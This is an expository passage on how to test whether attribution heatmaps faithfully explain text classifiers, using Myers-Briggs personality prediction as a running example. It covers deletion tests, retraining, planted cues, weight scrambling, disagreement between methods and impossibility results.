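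A blind test would make such judgements more informative. A researcher could remove the trait names from the word lists, add lists of random words that are equally common, and ask psychologists to match each list to a trait. With five traits, guessing would be right 20% of the time. For heatmaps, the researcher could show psychologists each text twice, once with the real colours and once with the same colours shuffled among the words, and ask them to pick the real one. If they can't tell which map is real, their ability to explain it afterwards isn't evidence that it makes psychological sense.

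## Deletion tests of faithfulness

A heatmap can make psychological sense and still highlight words that did not affect the prediction. To check for this, researchers delete the highest-scoring words and run the predictor again. If those words mattered, the prediction should weaken. Occlusion deletes words in the same way, but to produce the scores rather than to test existing ones.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

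DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of datasets for testing explanations, define the two most common measures. Let p(x) be the probability that the predictor gives its answer for the text x, and let r be the highest-scoring words:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(only r)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because the prediction should weaken without the important words. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because those words should support nearly the same prediction by themselves. The predictor from the earlier sections gives the toy post ("INTJ here, happiest alone, though I went to one party") a 0.73 probability of Introversion, and the measures come out as follows:

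| Top-ranked words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "INTJ" | 0.73 | 0 | 0.88 | −0.15 |
| "INTJ" and "alone" | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.88 | −0.15 |
| "party" | 0.88 | −0.15 | 0.27 | 0.46 |

As with occlusion, removing only "INTJ" changes nothing, but removing "alone" as well lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.27. Keeping only "INTJ" raises it to 0.88 because "party" is no longer there to lower it, so sufficiency is negative. Comprehensiveness doesn't reveal the leaked label's effect until the test removes both words, while sufficiency immediately shows that the label is enough to support the prediction. The last row shows the result when a map ignores signs and ranks "party" first.

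### The area over the perturbation curve

The results depend on how many words the test removes, so researchers usually remove more and more of them in order of score and average the falls in probability. A graph of the probability against the number of words removed is a perturbation curve, and the average fall is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For a text of N words,

AOPC = (1/N) × Σ [p(x) − p(x without the top i words)], with i going from 1 to N

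Suppose a map ranks the toy post's three relevant words as "INTJ", "alone", "party", and we delete them one after another in that order. The first deletion leaves the probability at 0.73, the second lowers it to 0.27, and the third raises it to 0.50. The falls from the original 0.73 are 0, 0.46 and 0.23, which average 0.23, the highest value that any order of the three words can give. Ranking "party" first gives the lowest average, −0.02.

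DeYoung and colleagues remove the top-ranked 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens at once, rather than one token at a time. In a 256-word fragment, that is about 3, 13, 26, 51 and 128 words. If the writer mentions "INTJ" ten times and the map ranks every mention at the top, removing 13 words removes all ten. The test can therefore confirm that a repeated label is important when occlusion would miss it.

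It needs a comparison with random scores, because removing half of any text is likely to affect the prediction. These are the results of DeYoung and colleagues for a BERT-based classifier of film reviews, with a measure of how well each map agreed with the evidence that people had marked (higher is better):

| Scores | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
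| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME did best on both deletion measures, but it agreed with people hardly more than random scores did. Attention agreed best with people, so anyone choosing a method by how sensible its highlights looked would have picked the wrong one, at least by the deletion tests.

### Why scores from different predictors are not comparable

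Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that a perfect map can get a mediocre score because of how the predictor works. They imagine two predictors that each add up four weighted inputs, with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. Both predictors output 1 when all four inputs are present, and the weights are the correct attribution scores. The average comprehensiveness is 0.75 for the first predictor and 0.90 for the second, only because the second relies mostly on one input.

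The AOPC also depends on the length of the text. The toy post has ten words, seven of which don't affect the prediction. If the test includes those seven, and the map correctly ranks them between "alone" and "party", the AOPC rises from 0.23 to 0.39 even though the map is no more faithful. It rises because the probability stays at 0.27 for seven more steps.

In real models the differences are large. On short restaurant and business reviews, Edin and colleagues found that the highest possible AOPC was typically about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model. A score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Their remedy is to place each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that predictor and text:

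normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

For the three relevant words in the toy post, the order "INTJ", "party", "alone" has an AOPC of 0.03. The lower and upper limits are −0.02 and 0.23, so the normalized score is about 0.2.

Finding the exact limits means trying every order of removal, and twelve words can be removed in 479 million orders. Edin and colleagues therefore use beam search, which builds the order one word at a time and keeps only the most promising candidates. Keeping five candidates, the search took about ten minutes for a 512-token text on a powerful graphics processor. Models trained on news articles needed a thousand candidates for stable limits, perhaps because some words matter only in combination.

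Normalization often changed which model seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but it rarely changed the ranking of methods within one model. A researcher can therefore compare integrated gradients with LIME on one introversion classifier without normalizing. But maps for different pairs of letters usually come from different classifiers, so a researcher would need to normalize before claiming that the thinking–feeling maps are more faithful than the intuition–sensing maps. If a classifier already rates a blank text 86% likely to be by an intuitive writer, removing every word from a post rated 90% lowers the probability by only four points, however good the map is.

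### Methods that resemble the test

Deletion tests also favour methods that work by deletion. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, prove that occlusion gets the best possible result on two published tests. One measures how often removing the top-scoring word changes the model's answer. The other removes each word separately and correlates the drops in probability with the method's scores. Occlusion scores are those same drops, so the correlation is always 1.

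On the toy post, the less useful map scores higher on this second test. Occlusion marks only "party", and its rank correlation with the effects of single deletions is 1. Shapley values also mark "INTJ" and "alone", so their correlation is only 0.65, even though marking "INTJ" reveals the leaked label.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency remove words in groups, so occlusion has no guaranteed win there. But Zhou and Shah point out that a program can search directly for the ranking that does best on them. Using beam search on sentences from film reviews, they got these results from a RoBERTa classifier:

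| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 |

The search took slightly less time than LIME. Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who accepts these measures as the definition of a good explanation would use another method. They expected the search might exploit quirks of the model, but its rankings held up about as well as the others when they added random noise, and it also did well on most of their other tests. The search produces only a ranking, though, so a heatmap based on it couldn't show how much more the top word mattered than the next.

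The direct search is a reasonable choice if a ranking is enough, but its high scores aren't independent evidence of faithfulness because the search optimizes for them. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to any method that masks words and then scores best on a test that does the same.

### Soft-NC and Soft-NS

The tests so far use only the order of the scores. Zhao and Shan, who developed ReAGent, also proposed two measures that use their sizes, Soft-NS for sufficiency and Soft-NC for comprehensiveness. All scores must lie between 0 and 1. For Soft-NS, a program keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, so it keeps a token scoring 0.8 in about 80% of trials, and sets the embeddings of the others to zero. For Soft-NC, it removes each token with that probability instead. Then

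Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D_kept) / D₀

Soft-NC = D_removed / D₀

where each D is a distance between the model's original output probabilities and its new ones, and D₀ is the distance when every token is blank. Higher is better for both. Soft-NC can exceed 1, because removing only the supporting evidence may change the output more than removing everything. In the toy post, removing "INTJ" and "alone" moves the probability to 0.27, about twice as far by this distance as the 0.50 for an empty text.

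Huang and Chan found that a map can do well on both the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests without containing any information about which words matter. For example, if a map gives every word a score of 0.9, the sufficiency test keeps 90% of the text, so the output hardly changes, and the comprehensiveness test removes 90% of it, so the output changes a lot.

Something similar happened with real maps of film reviews on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

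| Method | Average number of words kept | Original Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |

Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, came first, and random scores came second, ahead of every established method. Grad-ELLM combines attention with gradients and also produces high scores on average.

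Their correction raises all the scores in a map to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a fixed share π. Squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, for example, lowers their average from 0.5 to 0.36 without changing their order. Every method then keeps the same expected share of words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and take the area under the resulting curve. These are the corrected results, averaged over five tasks:

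| Method | Llama, Soft-NS | Llama, Soft-NC | Mistral-7B, Soft-NS | Mistral-7B, Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.761 | 0.419 | 0.502 |
| Gradient | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.490 |
| Input times gradient | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
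| Attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |

On sufficiency, every method now beats random scores, and all except ReAGent are within 0.02 of one another. ReAGent's poor result casts some doubt on its earlier success with the uncorrected measures, although Huang and Chan ran it with reduced settings to save time.

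Comprehensiveness barely separates the methods on Mistral, where random scores rank in the middle. The larger differences on Llama come mostly from one task, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, where the values run from 1.56 to 2.40. Averaged over the other four tasks, Grad-ELLM scores 0.55, below attention and Value Zeroing at 0.57 each. Huang and Chan also chose how many layers Grad-ELLM combines by testing several numbers on these same measures and keeping the best for each dataset and model, which gives it an unfair advantage.

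The film reviews are the most relevant task for personality prediction. With Llama, five of the eight methods had a lower Soft-NC than random scores on the longer reviews. These low scores may partly reflect the test itself, since blanking out embeddings creates unnatural inputs. Even so, they give little reason to trust a heatmap of a long post without testing it first.

### Removing words and retraining

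If accuracy falls after a deletion, the predictor may have lost useful information, or it may just handle text with gaps poorly. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) separates these two causes with a method called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). ROAR removes the highest-scoring parts of every training and test example, trains a new model from scratch on what is left, and measures its accuracy.

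Their original model identified 76.68% of the photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a uniform colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a model trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still in the altered images, but the original model couldn't use it. With retraining, plain gradients and integrated gradients were no better than random scores at finding the informative pixels.

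ROAR, however, tests whether the remaining data contain enough information to predict the label, while a heatmap is meant to show what a particular model used. The retrained model need not work like the original. Suppose an introversion classifier relies entirely on type names, and its heatmaps correctly highlight them. A researcher then masks every type name and trains a new classifier, which learns to use words such as "alone" and does almost as well. The small fall in accuracy shows that the posts contain other evidence of the type, but it doesn't show that the original classifier used that evidence or that its heatmaps were wrong. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the same distinction between measuring one particular model and identifying the key features of a dataset.

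Hooker and colleagues defend the test by pointing out that when accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very probably informative to the original model. When accuracy doesn't fall, the removed inputs may have been useless, or the remaining inputs may have contained the same information.

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) adapted ROAR to text and tried to deal with this redundancy. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking "great" leaves "liked", which still shows that the review is positive. The method therefore masks the top tenth of the tokens, retrains the model, recomputes the scores with the new model, and masks another tenth. If the first model relied on "great", the second should rely on "liked" and score it highly, so that "liked" is masked next. On hospital notes about diabetes, which are long and repetitive,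 gradients beat random scores only with this recursive version.

Across eight datasets and two kinds of model, no method was consistently the most faithful. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients and was rarely worth it. The recursive test addresses the original question even less directly, though, because the heatmaps in each round explain a different model.

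ROAR also takes a lot of computation. With four pairs of MBTI letters, nine levels of masking and five repetitions to average out chance, a researcher would have to train 180 classifiers for each attribution method. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR persistently favours blurry maps, so a method may do well by spreading its scores over neighbouring areas.

Madsen and colleagues later avoided the retraining by fine-tuning their classifier with random masks, which teaches it to handle missing words. They can then mask the top tokens, recalculate the scores and mask more, all with the same model. They also check at each step that the masked text still resembles the training data. This seems the best deletion test for anyone training a new personality classifier, because it measures the model that the heatmap is supposed to explain.

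### A worked case from dementia detection

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde also ran deletion tests on three versions of a dementia classifier, which, like a personality classifier, labels speakers based on how they talk. They trained BERT on 105 interviews and 108 descriptions of a picture, then tested it on another 48 descriptions, half of them by people with dementia. The standard classifier receives the transcript and computes its answer at the opening marker. The prompted classifier does the same, but its input also includes "Patient has diagnosis" followed by a mask token. DAPF receives the same input as the prompted classifier but predicts the masked word, choosing among "healthy" and words associated with dementia.

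DAPF was the most accurate, at 83% against 81% for the other two. The position of its masked word also contained the most information about the diagnosis, according to simple probes of the final layer.

The researchers then used integrated gradients to score each token's contribution to the probability of dementia. In the deletion test, they masked the tokens with the highest positive scores and measured how far the probability fell. In the insertion test, they started from a masked text, restored those tokens, and measured how far it rose. Positive values are good in both:

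| Model | Deletion, top 5% | Deletion, top 20% | Deletion, top 50% | Insertion, top 5% | Insertion, top 20% | Insertion, top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPF | 0.008 | 0.006 | −0.032 | −0.019 | −0.035 | −0.092 |
| Standard | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.037 | 0.081 | 0.122 |
| Prompted | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.079 | 0.123 |

DAPF did worst. Restoring the words that its explanations marked as evidence of dementia made it less likely to predict dementia. The prompted classifier received the same prompt and performed like the standard one, so the prompt itself doesn't explain the difference. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde conclude that a model can represent the diagnosis well and still have unfaithful word-level explanations.

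The warning is fair, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. The researchers didn't normalize the results, so DAPF may have had less room to change. All the deletion effects are small, and most are no larger than their standard deviations over five training runs. If the averages include the healthy speakers, as they seem to, many of the original probabilities were probably near zero and could hardly fall. Measuring changes in the logit would help with this.

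The insertion test is also unclear. According to the formulas, it starts with only the selected tokens masked and then restores them, which would recreate the original text and give the same results as deletion. The results differ, so the actual starting text must have had other tokens masked too.

When the researchers ranked tokens by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, masking the top half raised the prompted classifier's probability of dementia by 39 percentage points. This happened partly because many of the masked words had counted against dementia, as "party" counts against introversion in the toy post. But the gaps might also have raised the probability by making the transcript resemble the speech of someone with dementia. The study didn't compare these results with a random ranking. Masking the same number of randomly chosen words would show how much of the rise came from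 the gaps.

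## Tests with a known answer, and limits that can be proved

Deletion tests are hard to interpret because nobody knows which words a real predictor relied on. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a predictor to rely on a token they chose in advance. They insert a made-up token into some of the training texts, make the class label depend on it, and check whether each attribution method ranks that token first.

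### Planted cues

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tried this on sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews, and Wikipedia comments that people had labelled toxic or harmless. They enlarged each dataset by 20% with copies of existing texts, inserted new tokens into the copies, and let only those tokens determine the label. They planted three types of cue:

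- Single token: "#0" means class 0 and "#1" means class 1.
- Token in context: "#0" and "#1" have these meanings only if a third special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens appear, and whichever comes first gives the class.

The tests with two-token cues also included ordinary texts with a single special token added and the label unchanged, so that one special token alone did not predict the label.

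They then confirmed that the cues worked. On new texts that all contained a cue, BERT was at least 99.7% accurate, and so was an LSTM, the older kind of network in the dispute about attention. The same networks trained only on the original data scored 50% on these texts, so only the cues indicated the class. Accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed.

The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top (first for single tokens, in the top two for the other cues). It covers whole film reviews, which are the closest of the three datasets to forum posts in length.

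| Method | BERT, single | BERT, in context | BERT, pair | LSTM, single | LSTM, in context | LSTM, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Mean of the gradient | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Input times gradient | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
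| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown token | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The gradient norm, the crudest method, did best on BERT. It scored 0.87 or better there on every combination of dataset and cue, but on the LSTM it typically found only one token of each pair. Averaging the slopes instead of taking their norm cut the score on BERT from 0.99 to 0.41. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline did no better on BERT than input times gradient, whether it used 100 steps or 1,000. Aghababaei and colleagues preferred that baseline for their agency model, so a setting that works well for one predictor may not suit another.

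However, the gradient norm still has no sign, and the test doesn't cover redundancy. In all three types, removing one planted token destroys the cue, whereas in the toy post either "INTJ" or "alone" is enough on its own. A method could therefore score perfectly on this test and still leave "INTJ" white in the toy post.

Cues in real data are also rarer and less reliable than these. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews and trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews as positive or negative. One name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained these names, swapping the "negative" actor into positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%. At 1%, the model misclassified every review with the wrong actor. A name that matched its class only 80% of the time still had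 a small effect.

If a personality classifier learns accidental cues as readily, a small number of users could create one. In the Kaggle data, 0.3% of the fragments is about 130, or the posts of about 26 people. The classifier could learn to treat a catchphrase shared by a small group of ESTJs as a sign of the type.

Eshuijs and colleagues then checked whether each method gave the planted name a higher score than a random name in the same place. LIME and their own method, Head-based Token Attribution, both did this better than integrated gradients. Their method multiplies each token's attention weight by the effect that its value would have on the logit. In the section on attention, this calculation gave "INTJ" more weight than "here". The method needs one run of the model, whereas LIME needs 3,000. However, it can highlight a final full stop just because the model has collected information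 from the whole sentence there.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) ran a similar test on the latents of a sparse autoencoder, using pairs of sentences that differed by a known change in sentiment. When the change added sentiment, the attribution scores picked out the right latents with an AUC of 0.79. When it removed sentiment, the AUC was 0.52, about the same as guessing. A personality heatmap probably has the same weakness, since it can't colour a word the writer never used, even if the word's absence affected the prediction.

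Some papers use "ground truth" for something much weaker. Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, asked GPT-4.1 to rank the words that justified each label, then scored attribution methods by how well they matched its ranking. GPT-4.1 had no access to the internals of the models under study, so the comparison measures plausibility. If a classifier relied on a planted nonsense word, a correct heatmap would score badly on this test.

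### A planted cue for Myers-Briggs posts

A similar test for the Kaggle data could use a nonsense word, "blenth", and tie it to ESTJ. This type has the less common letter in all four pairs, so a classifier that ignored the word and guessed the common letters would be wrong every time. The procedure would be:

1. Remove type names and type jargon from all the posts, so that no real giveaway competes with the planted one.
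2. Divide the users into training and test groups before cutting their posts into fragments.
3. Copy a fifth of the training fragments, chosen regardless of type. Insert "blenth" at a random place in each copy and label the copy ESTJ.
4. Insert a second nonsense word, "dorvil", into the same number of ordinary fragments without changing their labels.
5. Add both words to the tokenizer's vocabulary so that neither gets split.
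6. Fine-tune the four classifiers. Adding "blenth" to a test fragment should now produce E, S, T and J almost every time, and adding "dorvil" should change very little. Classifiers that trained on the original data should ignore both words.
7. Put both words into test fragments, make heatmaps with each method, and count how often "blenth" ranks first.

A random map of a 256-word fragment would rank "blenth" first about once in 256 tries. A map that ranks "dorvil" nearly as high is probably highlighting strange words in general. Signed methods should also show "blenth" as evidence for Extraversion and against Introversion.

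Two harder versions of the test would be closer to real posts. In one, "blenth" counts after "I'm a" but not after "my sister is a". In the other, the fragments contain two nonsense words and either one alone is enough, as in the toy predictor. Occlusion should fail on that version, and methods based on Shapley values should divide the credit between the two words.

Strictly, the results would apply only to the altered classifiers. But they would be a better guide to the original classifiers than results from film reviews, because the architecture and the kind of text would be the same.

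### Scrambling the model

A second kind of check, which needs no planted word, replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers. If the heatmap stays the same, it can't reflect what the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomized the weights of image classifiers layer by layer, starting from the output. They also trained models on shuffled labels and compared their maps with those from models trained on the correct labels.

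Plain gradient maps changed as layers of the network were made random, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as it works backward through the network, produced almost the same maps however much of the network was random. Those maps looked like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. With integrated gradients, the pattern of positive and negative scores was gone after several layers had become random, but a bird was still visible in the map, so someone judging by eye could easily have taken it for a real explanation.

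The bird stays visible because integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average slope by its distance from the baseline, which copies the picture into the map. But when Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) scrambled a BERT classifier of film reviews in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, the typical similarity between the old and new maps fell to about zero. They reason that a token's score is a sum over hundreds of numbers with no visible structure, so the effects of the multiplication mostly cancel out. They averaged over only ten sentences.

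Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, got less reassuring results from four BERT-like models on four datasets. They compared the maps from two models trained from different random starting points, and the maps from a trained model and a scrambled copy of it. For each pair of maps, they listed the top quarter of the tokens in each, then divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one.

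| Method | Two trained models | Trained and scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

Two random lists would overlap by about 14%. Only SHAP clearly distinguished a trained model from a scrambled one. But the scrambling was mild, because it affected only the layers on top of the main network. The researchers also ignored the signs of the gradient scores, which were what scrambling destroyed in the image experiments. The gradient norm may have done so badly here, despite doing so well on planted cues, because a token that the main network strongly amplifies can rank high whatever the top layers do with it.

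In a later paper on sentence-level scores, Zafar and colleagues repeated both comparisons. Sentence-level scores mostly did better than token-level scores with SHAP, but with integrated gradients they did better only in the comparison between two trained models.

A useless method can also pass a scrambling test. For example, a program that used the model's weights as the seed for random colours would produce a completely different map after the weights were scrambled. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore treats these checks as necessary but not sufficient. They are still worth running on a personality classifier, since randomizing the weights requires no training.

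The first column of the table shows a separate problem, which is that two models with nearly identical predictions share only 56–68% of their top words. Both models' heatmaps could still be correct. If a post contains several signs of introversion, one model may have learned to rely on "alone" and the other on "quiet".

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that this conflict is unavoidable when features carry overlapping information and equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. No ranking can then be faithful to each model, stay the same across the models, and put every pair of features in order. The proof is four lines long and has been checked by computer. A heatmap therefore explains one trained classifier, and the words that appear to reveal introversion may change when the classifier is retrained.

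### When methods disagree

Different methods can also give conflicting results for a single model. In one example from Bastings and colleagues, the gradient norm gave the word "eastwood" in a film review the highest score of any token, integrated gradients gave it a middling score, and LIME gave it the lowest.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, developed six measures of disagreement from interviews with 25 data scientists. Four of the measures compare the top words in two maps. Suppose one method's top three words are "alone" (+), "party" (−) and "quiet" (+), and another's are "party" (−), "alone" (+) and "quiet" (−).

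| Measure | Share of the top words that | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | are in both lists | 1.00 |
| Sign agreement | are in both lists with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | are in both lists at the same position | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | match in both sign and position | 0.00 |

The other two measures compare how the two methods rank a chosen set of words. One is a rank correlation, and the other is the share of word pairs that both methods put in the same order.

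On an LSTM that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This measure is strict because it counts a word only when both methods give it exactly the same rank. The texts averaged about 44 words, so two random rankings would match only about 2% of the time. The correlations, which are easier to interpret, were between 0.4 and 0.6 for LIME with the other methods and mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 for Kernel SHAP.

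One source of disagreement, according to *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), is the choice of baseline.

Of the 25 data scientists, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to another group of researchers and engineers and asked how they dealt with such conflicts. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the conflicts where it was an option.

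Going with the majority of methods is also unreliable, because methods that share an assumption tend to make the same mistakes. On the toy post, occlusion, input times gradient and sequential integrated gradients all give "INTJ" and "alone" a score of 0, and all three miss the leaked label. In the planted-cue test on BERT, input times gradient and integrated gradients with a zero baseline had identical scores and missed the same kinds of cue, while the gradient norm found them. Agreement between such methods is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. Agreement between a gradient method and a removal method is stronger evidence, but both can still fail on redundant words.

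Disagreement between methods can be more useful than agreement. On the toy post, occlusion gives "INTJ" a score of 0 and SHAP gives it 1, and neither is wrong. The difference suggests that another word provides the same evidence. Removing "INTJ" together with each of the other high-scoring words in turn would identify that word.

### What Bilodeau and colleagues proved

Choosing a better method can't solve every problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on all methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Completeness is the rule from integrated gradients that fixes the total of the scores. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score must depend only on its own function.

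The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and that the type of model is flexible enough to represent piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of a reasonable size meet the second condition.

Now suppose a user wants to know whether slightly more of some input would raise the output or lower it. For any score and any behaviour near the text in question, there is a model with exactly that score and that behaviour. No rule for reading the scores can therefore guarantee a better result than guessing. In symbols,

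sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where sensitivity and specificity are the rule's worst hit rates on the two kinds of model it is supposed to tell apart. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which also adds up to 1.

Two invented predictors show how this happens. Their only input is the number of times a writer uses "alone", and the table gives their logits for Introversion.

| Uses of "alone" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
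|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Predictor B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

For a post that uses "alone" four times, compared with a baseline of no uses, both logits rise from 0 to 2. Every complete method must therefore give "alone" a score of 2 in both cases, so the heatmaps are identical. But a fifth use would raise A's logit by 0.5 and lower B's by 1. A reader who took the positive score to mean that using the word more makes the writer look more introverted would be right about A but wrong about B.

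The theorem concerns the worst case, and a trained classifier might never behave like predictor B, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in less extreme cases. They prove that, for a family of very simple curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ordinary networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but didn't test text. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment, both at predicting the direction of an effect and at detecting whether an input had one. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

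The result doesn't cover every case. All the usual methods describe a linear model correctly. The plain gradient also reliably shows the effect of a small enough change, because it doesn't depend on a distant baseline. That is little help with text, where even the smallest edit replaces a whole token.

The theorem also doesn't cover changes that go all the way to the baseline, such as deleting every "alone" from the post. In the example, the score of 2 correctly gives the effect of that deletion for both predictions. When several words interact, a score can fail to give the effect of even such a deletion, as the SHAP score of "INTJ" does in the toy post.

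### Asking about one edit

Researchers can more practically ask a narrower question and test it directly. Bilodeau and colleagues show that running the model on enough altered inputs will detect whether it responds to a feature, but the number of runs needed grows quickly. In their example, checking ten features together takes about 20,000 runs. Testing one specific edit takes only two. To measure the effect of changing "alone" to "with friends", a researcher runs the classifier on both versions and subtracts the logits.

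Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, use such edits to check what heatmaps seem to imply. A model had correctly answered "yes" when asked whether two films were both documentaries. Integrated gradients and another method strongly highlighted the two uses of "documentary", which suggested that the model had compared them. But the answer stayed "yes" when the researchers changed either word, or both, to "romance". Changing both rules out the possibility that one remaining "documentary" was enough to keep the answer at "yes".

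*UNMASK* (2026) applies the idea to whole datasets. It finds cues that correlate with a label, edits them out, and measures how far the prediction moves. In a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, removing words that appear in both sentences lowered the probability of "follows" by 11 to 15 percentage points on average. Of ten suspected cues, six affected both BERT and RoBERTa and three affected only BERT, so a cue's presence in the data doesn't prove that a given model uses it.

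For a personality classifier, a researcher could take 200 fragments containing "party", replace the word with "meeting", and average the change in the Introversion logit, which takes 400 runs. "Meeting" has associations too, so trying several substitutes would be wise. The researcher also has to choose which words to test. A heatmap is a good source of candidates even when its scores are unreliable, but it may miss some cues, so it makes sense to add obvious ones such as type names.

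### Predictors built to be explained

Another approach is to build the predictor so that part of the explanation is exact. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which uses mask tokens as its baseline, describes Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs with 8 billion parameters. Just before the output, a special layer expresses the model's internal state as a sum of parts. Many of the parts stand for named concepts, from a library of more than 33,000, and others hold whatever the concepts don't capture. The final step is linear, so each part makes its own contribution to a logit:

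logit = contributions of named concepts + contribution of everything else

The contributions add up exactly. A researcher could subtract the sum for "introvert" from the sum for "extravert" to see how much more each concept contributed to one answer than to the other.

Guide Labs compared models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer caused some loss in performance, which is the usual worry about such designs, but the loss was small and didn't grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and routed more of each prediction through them. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

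The exact sum covers only the step from concepts to answer. An ordinary transformer still computes the concepts from the tokens, so a token heatmap still needs an attribution method. If a concept for personality tests contributed 1.5 to the answer "introvert", the researcher would know that test-related language mattered, but not which words. If "INTJ" and "alone" were redundant, masking either one would still change nothing. A planted-cue test on Steerling-8B would show how accurate its token scores are when cues are redundant.

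Logistic regression on word counts, a much simpler predictor, also has exact scores for words. It gives each word a fixed weight, and the word's contribution to the logit is its weight times its count. With a baseline of zero counts, integrated gradients, SHAP and occlusion all return that same number. But the predictor gives "party" the same weight in "I love a party" and "I dread a party".

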